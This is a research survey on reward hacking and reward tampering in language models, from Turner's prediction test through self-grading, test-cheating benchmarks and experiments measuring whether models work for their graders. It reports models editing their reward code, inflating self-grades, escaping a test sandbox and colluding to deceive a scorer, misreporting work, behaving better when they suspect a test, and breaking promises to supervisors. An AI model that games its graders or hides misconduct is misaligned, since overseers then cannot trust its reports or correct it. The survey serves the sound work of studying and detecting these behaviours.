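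Critics object that the number of goals that could lead to scheming means little without evidence about which goals networks tend to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the order of events in training may matter too much for their model to be useful. For example, an AI penalised for a hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Their model explains well why performance in training cannot reveal a motive, but it gives no firm probabilities for the motives in the table.

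### Turner's revision and a test

In December 2025, Turner returned to the 2022 essay because people often asked whether reward hacking by language models had refuted it. Turner thought it had not, because the essay was about models that want the reward signal itself, whereas a model that hardcodes the answers to tests has found an unintended way to complete its task. Turner also cited an experiment in which a language model altered its own reward function in far fewer than 1 percent of trials.

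Turner still held that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. Turner had become less confident in the last claim, which is a prediction.

Turner once argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training, before it was likely to know what reward was. He withdrew this argument because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

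Turner gave two further reasons for considering reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022. Language models are trained on many descriptions of AIs that try to maximise reward, and may come to act the same way because they identify themselves as AIs. Giving a model particular priorities had also proved easier than Turner expected, so developers could probably instruct or train one to prioritise reward.

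A model's written reasoning may not show whether it wants reward. If it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the texts it was trained on.

Turner therefore proposed a test. The prediction would fail if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication described a system trained by reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

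- When it has a clear choice between increasing its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without increasing the signal, it chooses the signal more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
- This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or stored values, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

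A second prediction, about the cause, would fail if a system met these conditions and there was good evidence that it was not just imitating text about AI in its training data. For example, researchers might get the same result with a model trained without such text.

No published result appears to have met the first test by early December 2026. Højmark and colleagues provide the closest evidence from language models. They found that successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed what the checkpoints believed a grader wanted, even against the wishes of users or developers. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning without safety training, but the experiments did not test whether the model would interfere with the reward signal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a model that did whatever it thought reward models would rate highly, even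 when it knew the ratings were flawed. Anthropic had deliberately trained it to do this, so it does not meet the second condition.

The REALab agents that Uesato and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning come closer in some ways, because they tampered with their feedback in most episodes and did little of their actual task. But the researchers tested only one kind of task in one simulated world, and they measured how often the agents tampered, not what they did when offered the choice Turner describes. The agents had not been trained on stories about AI, so imitating such stories cannot explain their behaviour.

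Some readers doubted that Turner's distinction matters much in practice, since a deployed model may have no reward signal to overwrite. Others replied that models may continue to learn after deployment, and that developers need to know whether to protect the signal itself. The distinction can also be hard to apply. In one case from the discussion, a model asked to make a program run faster overwrote the timer to read zero. By the definitions used here, this was reward tampering because it falsified an input to the reward function. But the behavior does not show whether the model wanted a higher reward or was only trying to produce the low number it had been asked for.

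## Language models that tampered with their own scoring, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned to game easy tasks would go on to edit its own reward. Their paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, describes a sequence of tasks that the model could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide work it had not done. The final task, which the researchers used for testing but not training, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

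The model edited its reward in far fewer than 1 percent of trials, a result Turner later cited. These edits were reward tampering, whereas flattering a user only exploits a badly chosen reward. Training had never rewarded the model for editing the code, so the behaviour probably carried over from the milder tasks. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, the edits became rarer but did not stop. The researchers had designed the sequence of tasks to lead toward tampering and had given the model access to the reward code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this progression can happen, but little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

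### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their tampering theorem on language models by letting some of the models set their own reward. Developers increasingly have models judge answers in training, including their own, so a model may gain some control over its reward without anyone intending it.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the control condition, the model gave an answer and an outside score set its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside score still set the reward. In the "selfgrade"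 condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The training algorithm was REINFORCE, modified to subtract a running average of past rewards from each new reward. Suppose that average is 0.5, and a model in the selfgrade condition writes a poor summary and grades it 0.9. The difference is 0.4, so the update makes both the poor summary and the high grade more likely. A good summary with a grade of 0.3 would become less likely.

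Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 in the selfgrade condition, while its actual score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. A model can inflate its grades and still learn the task, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got 75 percent of problems right.

The models in the honest and selfgrade conditions graded themselves under the same prompt, which didn't indicate whether the grade counted. The extra inflation must therefore have come from the training updates rather than from reasoning about the reward. This was wireheading, but it is not evidence of reward-seeking. The researchers had connected the models' grades to the reward themselves, as Olds had connected the lever in his experiments with rats.

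Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average score. In the selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that a guaranteed reward for a high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. But the measure may explain part of the difference, because inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the score. A model that is right 80 percent of the time can inflate its grades by at most 0.20.

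Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation. In the honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Training gave the model no incentive to correct this overconfidence, since its grade did not affect the reward. Some of the gap may also come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score for using different words from the reference.

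These were small models with a very simple way to tamper. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Language models that cheat usually exploit a weakness in the task or its tests rather than tamper with the reward function. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat this way. They trained a model on coding tasks like those the company uses to train its products, and the model learned to hack the tasks. It also attempted sabotage and misbehaved in other ways that the tasks had not rewarded.

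This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier experiment that gave the effect its name. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. One explanation is that the training changes the character the model plays. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious than careless, and a malicious character would do other harmful things too.

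On this explanation, a model could become dangerous by learning to hack without wanting reward. Sabotage is evidence about whether a model would harm someone, but it does not show whether the model is seeking a higher score. A reward-seeker would have reason to sabotage a project only if it expected a grader to approve.

The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to hack tasks where the harm was minor greatly increased successful hacking on more serious ones. It describes a set of 8,993 model-written tasks that vary in how much harm a hack would do and whether anyone is overseeing the work. Each prompt explains how the reward will be calculated. People who checked the tasks found that 88 percent of those meant to be hackable worked as intended, so flawed tasks are unlikely to account for a large effect.

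Hacking can spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Those that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the record marked the cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent for agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent for those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

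Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, which suggests that imitation accounts for some of the spread. An agent seeking reward from its grader would have much less reason to copy a rejected cheat than an accepted one, because the label is evidence of what the grader will reward.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Feeding the scorer false information would count as reward tampering, whereas stealing the answers would be a hack that left the scoring intact.

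### Permission to cheat

One way to stop misconduct from spreading is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on the coding tasks. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model still learns to hack, but the hack is now something a well-meaning assistant might do.

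A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model is 99 percent likely to play a helpful character and 1 percent likely to play a malicious one. Without permission to cheat, the helpful character cheats 1 percent of the time and the malicious one 90 percent. If training treats cheating as evidence of character, one cheat raises the probability of the malicious character to (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9), or about 48 percent. If permission makes the helpful character cheat 90 percent of the time too, cheating is no longer evidence of character, and the probability of the malicious one stays at 1 percent.

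Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its products. In their own experiments, they trained models on insecure code, on answers in the persona of Hitler and on obvious lies, each time with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well on ordinary test questions but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts with a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning.

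Later work suggests that the model responds to how closely a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined the network's internal activity just before it answered. The prompts that brought back the most misconduct produced activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word, which should rarely come up by accident, to mark the setting where bad behaviour was acceptable. Prompts that mentioned a "quarantine mode" without the invented word could still bring the behaviour back. Prompts that negated the original instruction often did too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

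Other remedies can also fail when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2 percent. But when the researchers asked for the answers to be formatted as Python code, the rates were 22.3 and 31.2 percent, even with only 20 percent insecure code in the training data. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

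The triggers for misaligned answers can seem unrelated to the harm. After training on one-fifth poisonous fish recipes and four-fifths safe recipes for other dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

These experiments used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, whereas Anthropic used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found less leakage, but still some, when the examples came from the model itself and, in another experiment, when they included written reasoning. Leakage in Anthropic's products may therefore be smaller than in the experiments, but good behaviour on standard tests would not rule it out. A developer who also wants the model not to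 cheat still has to fix the tests that allow cheating or penalise it.

### How often current models cheat

Published cheating rates vary widely, partly because testers define cheating differently and partly because some tasks make it easier. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from nearby files or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. The rate at which models exploited these shortcuts ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model. Each rate counts both tampering and ordinary shortcuts.

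Cybersecurity tests have produced much higher rates. In these tests, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, so a model that finds the flag elsewhere can pass without doing the work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and had all the attempts audited. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but 26.1 percent counting only passes without cheating. Models cheated by looking up published solutions and reading flags from the files that ran the test. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, another set of security tests, though that is a share of all logs, not just of passes.

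Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest version of the instruction listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

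In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. Both times the model obtained information it was not supposed to have, but METR does not say the model changed its score directly.

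The model cheated so much that METR could not measure how capable it was. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
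| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust estimate. It noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less in tests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Cawley (2026) covered the results for TechRadar on 6 December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched that week. Its reward-hacking test measures how often each of 20 models cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios are set in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

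| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

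OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between a rate of 1 percent and a rate of 50 percent is too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

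Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report this. The deletion was harmful and unintended, but it did not tamper with the scoring. The overall cheating rates therefore do not measure how often a model tampers with its reward.

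Subtracting the rates from METR's finding also would not measure improvement since June, because the tasks and definitions differ. Gray Swan's comparison of models in its own test is stronger evidence that developers can make visible cheating rare.

### What a low rate leaves open

The measured rate of cheating depends on how often a model cheats and how often the test detects it. A rate of 1 percent could come from a model that cheats in 1 run out of 100 and is always caught, or from one that cheats in 1 run out of 10 and is caught one time in ten. Training that penalises detected cheating can lower the measured rate either by making the model cheat less or by making its cheating harder to detect.

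peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found signs of a problem of this kind. On peralice's own benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and hardly at all in most environments. Opus 5.5, with which it had tied in Gray Swan's test, cheated in about 30 percent. At first peralice thought that even some of Fable's recorded cheating was a mistake by the graders. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its work, stating numbers that differed from those in its code in ways that mattered.

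In one environment that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, peralice added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The newer model may behave better when it believes it is being tested. If so, a model that recognises a test will look more honest than it is in use. Alternatively, it may have taken the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which would be less worrying. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

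High rates of reward hacking can also be misleading. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which an Astra model older than GPT-6.2 played chess against a strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to work out its own moves. The model played five further games without the engine, and lost. It may have honestly taken its tools to be part of its ability, although that doesn't explain why it failed to mention the engine. Alternatively, it may have been pursuing only what the test would accept, and changed its behaviour when the rules became clear.

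METR argues that visible misconduct can be reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR took this as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to hide them.

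METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw it reason about the evaluation it was in. Fewer faults could also mean that the developer had succeeded in training the model not to cheat. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell the difference without deep access to the company's internal systems.

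Even a model that never cheats, in tests or in use, might still be seeking reward. Gray Swan's scenarios record only what an agent did. Finding out why requires tests that change what the model believes its grader will reward.

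## Measuring whether a language model works for its grader, 2026

A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developers behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers need to observe the model when it believes the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, or find other evidence of why it acts as it does.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

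One source of evidence is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

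They studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Metagaming became more common on hard engineering tasks, in games, and on alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to deceive or cheat. On the alignment tests, the model also wrote more often that it might be in such a test. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stretch of training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

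Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. In a question-and-answer test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. That reasoning did not increase when scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which removed the conflict between answering well and being deployed.

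Some of the reasoning was about avoiding detection. In another test, the model answered a private survey that would affect which upgrades it received, and then had to send a copy of its answers to a safety board. It considered whether a "hidden evaluation" would compare the two versions. During training, the model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. A search for words like "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning, and the researchers noticed the change in wording only after extensive manual review.

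A model can reason about what a grader will reward and then do something else, so this reasoning alone does not show that the model works for the grader. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started, and successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of training.

OpenAI later gave o3 more training, including alignment training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint from capabilities training with the released model.

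| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming task that cannot be solved | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Opportunity to falsify logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The researchers could not yet tell whether the apparent success with falsified logs meant that the model had begun to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 0.03 percent of sampled replies from ChatGPT.

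### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes may not determine what it does. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore asked whether a model would behave differently if it believed something else about the grader.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, which are invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true. They preferred this to stating the claim in a prompt, where a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. Most of the claims were about three choices of coding style with no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when one occurs.

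The method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores for comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership wants loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents. These describe what the party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the tested model cannot simply imitate what it reads.
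3. One copy of the tested model trains on the documents from the first world, and another copy on those from the second.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

A model that works for the grader will use more comprehensions in the first world than in the second. One that works for OpenAI's leadership will use more in the second, and one that ignores both will write similar code in each.

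The method needs two parties because changing a model's belief about only one can give ambiguous results. If a model learned only that the grader liked comprehensions and then used more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users liked them too. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and used comprehensions. Such models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift did not show whom they were trying to please. Giving the other party the opposite preference prevents a model from inferring that both want the same thing.

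For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants f, grader does not)

R is the share of programs that have the feature, and logit R is the logarithm of the odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If one copy uses comprehensions in 75 percent of programs and the other in 50 percent, the odds are 3 and 1, so the gap is ln 3 − ln 1, or about 1.1. A rise from 90 to 96.4 percent is only about 6 percentage points, but it also triples the odds, from 9 to 27, and gives the same gap. Using the logit keeps a rate close to 0 or 100 percent from hiding a strong preference. The researchers adjust the rates slightly so that exactly 0 or 100 percent does not give an infinite result.

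### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is working for, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known goal. Each was a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In the training examples, the three parties wanted different things and the model did what its assigned party wanted. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in these examples so that pleasing that party appeared to be the model's own goal.

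On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models worked for. For instance, when the grader and users disagreed, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two worlds.

On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. When asked directly whom it worked for, it named users 82 percent of the time, whereas the other two models named the party they were trained to please 99 and 94 percent of the time. The original gpt-oss-120b had also favoured the grader, and the training moved the model toward users.

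That explanation is plausible, but it makes the method more convincing as a measure of change between checkpoints than as a measure of whom a model favours overall. If the documents about the grader were more believable than the others, every model would appear to favour the grader. That bias could not easily explain why one checkpoint favoured the grader more than another after both were trained on the same documents.

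### How o3 changed during training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They added a fictional European law as a fourth party, expecting it to have little influence. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two opposite worlds, and gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

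On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. How strongly they favored one of the other parties over another changed much less, so training had not just made the model more responsive to any preference it read about.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but weaker on standard programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. When the grader disagreed with users on the ethical-dilemma tasks, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was only 17 percent. The researchers do not know why the results differed across tasks.

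The overall trend may be partly or wholly due to later checkpoints thinking about the documents more often while they worked. In ten of the task types, among the samples with the longest reasoning, the earliest checkpoint mentioned the preferences from the documents about 1 percent of the time and the latest about 11 percent. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. This supports their interpretation, but the check used little data, keeping at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's samples on any of those ten task types.

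### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model could complete a programming task only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

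The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise. The last column shows the gap, calculated from these rates using the formula.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87 percent rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make the model much less honest. The other copy changed much more and nearly always kept its promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

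Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than the original. The researchers suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty made the subject more salient. This could also account for part of the fall to 9 percent, but not for the difference between the two late copies, because both were trained on documents about honesty.

In one example the researchers chose, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail if the model stopped there. It then made the promise and broke it. On a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one later.

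The results suggest that a model can behave honestly in a test because it believes the grader is checking for honesty. Such a model might behave differently if that belief changed.

### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research supplied two more models for the method to distinguish, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Redwood had trained both by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

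On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them than when the opposing party did, averaged over the three opposing parties. The difference was 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. In Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

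The documents did not mention editing tests, and a model that edits tests gains nothing by using comprehensions. Learning to hack apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to whatever it thought a grader wanted, which a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain. These figures are for one feature on short tasks. On the other features and tasks, the hacking models also generally favoured the grader more than the original models did, except for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task.

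Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method as an early warning, though they have not yet tested this. A sudden rise in the gap during training might mean that the grader has begun to reward behaviour that the model recognises as unintended.

### How far the results reach

The findings about o3 come from a single training run and checkpoints without safety training, so they do not show how the released model would behave. Nearly all the tasks were short programming problems, but the researchers are most concerned about long projects, such as AI systems doing AI research.

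The results also depend on the implanted beliefs. A search of about 80,000 samples for signs of doubt found only one in which a model wrote that the information about the grader might be a "red herring". The search could not detect unwritten doubts, and more capable models may be better at noticing that someone has altered their beliefs. Training on the documents might also change a model in ways unrelated to those beliefs.

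A failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero might only mean that the method needed further adjustment. They also compared the grader with only three other parties, and an untested influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have outweighed all four.

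### Looking inside the network

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes these experiments, which used a somewhat different version of that model.

The researchers used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. They applied it at 50 random points in each training episode and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader that the model in training had not mentioned. Usually the model in training seemed only to be noting that someone would grade its work. Sometimes it seemed to be considering how to please or exploit the grader, almost always in coding tasks that Anthropic had classified as vulnerable to this. Both kinds of awareness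 became more common during training, but the passive kind increased more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

The translation tool can produce false descriptions, so the researchers checked its results with probes. They recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions stating, for example, that a language model would grade the code's style. The difference between the activations for the short phrase and those for a longer version gives a direction that should correspond to awareness of a grader. In the vulnerable tasks, activations lay further in this direction in episodes where the translation tool's output indicated such awareness.

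Anthropic tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour by suppressing activity along similar directions while the model worked, a technique called steering. The model became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward. This is good evidence that awareness of a grader caused some of the model's behaviour, but the effects were mainly on how it presented its work. The researchers did not measure other effects or test whether strengthening the awareness would make the model cheat more.

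The model showed little awareness of graders when Anthropic's staff used it for real work. Editing training prompts to look more like real use reduced the model's mannerisms and reward, but reduced its awareness only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also have encouraged the mannerisms. Anthropic did not consider the results concerning for the model's alignment, but concluded that excessive awareness of graders could make a model behave differently in use than in training.

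An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed similar signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in the model's activations in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports how often the model referred to a grader in its written reasoning. At the start of reinforcement learning, it did so in most long coding episodes where the prompt had not mentioned one. Unlike in o3, the rate changed little during training. The model may have acquired the habit earlier, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make such reasoning more common. By the end of training, the rate was about 5 percent in tasks related to alignment. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Anthropic model, so a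 model can reason about graders often without cheating often.

### Offering a model control of its reward

In an honest test, developers truthfully tell a model that it can control its own reward, for instance by entering its own score for the current task, and then let it do so. They use no false documents and don't hide the test's purpose. A model that seeks reward for its own sake should take control of the reward, even if that means leaving the task unfinished, while a model that aims to do the task should keep working. Turner's proposed test of his prediction about reward depends on a similar choice.

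If a model repeatedly accepted an offer to give up its task and set its own score, that would be strong evidence that it wanted reward, provided it had not taken the offer as an instruction. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a suspicious reward-seeker might refuse just as a model with no interest in reward would. Suppose a model expects a reward of 0.6 for doing the task, 1 for accepting a genuine offer, and 0 for accepting an offer that is a trap. Accepting has the higher expected reward only if the model thinks the offer is more than 60 percent likely to be genuine. Developers who wanted to use such tests would have to make offers that models could believe, and honor them.

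Højmark and colleagues found that models' suspicion was a problem when prompts openly stated the grader's preferences, because the results depended on whether a model took the prompt at face value. The preferences were invented, and the models could not set their own reward. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward an even one, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4. In coding tasks, both early and late checkpoints tended to follow the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one, unlike the trend the researchers had found with implanted beliefs.

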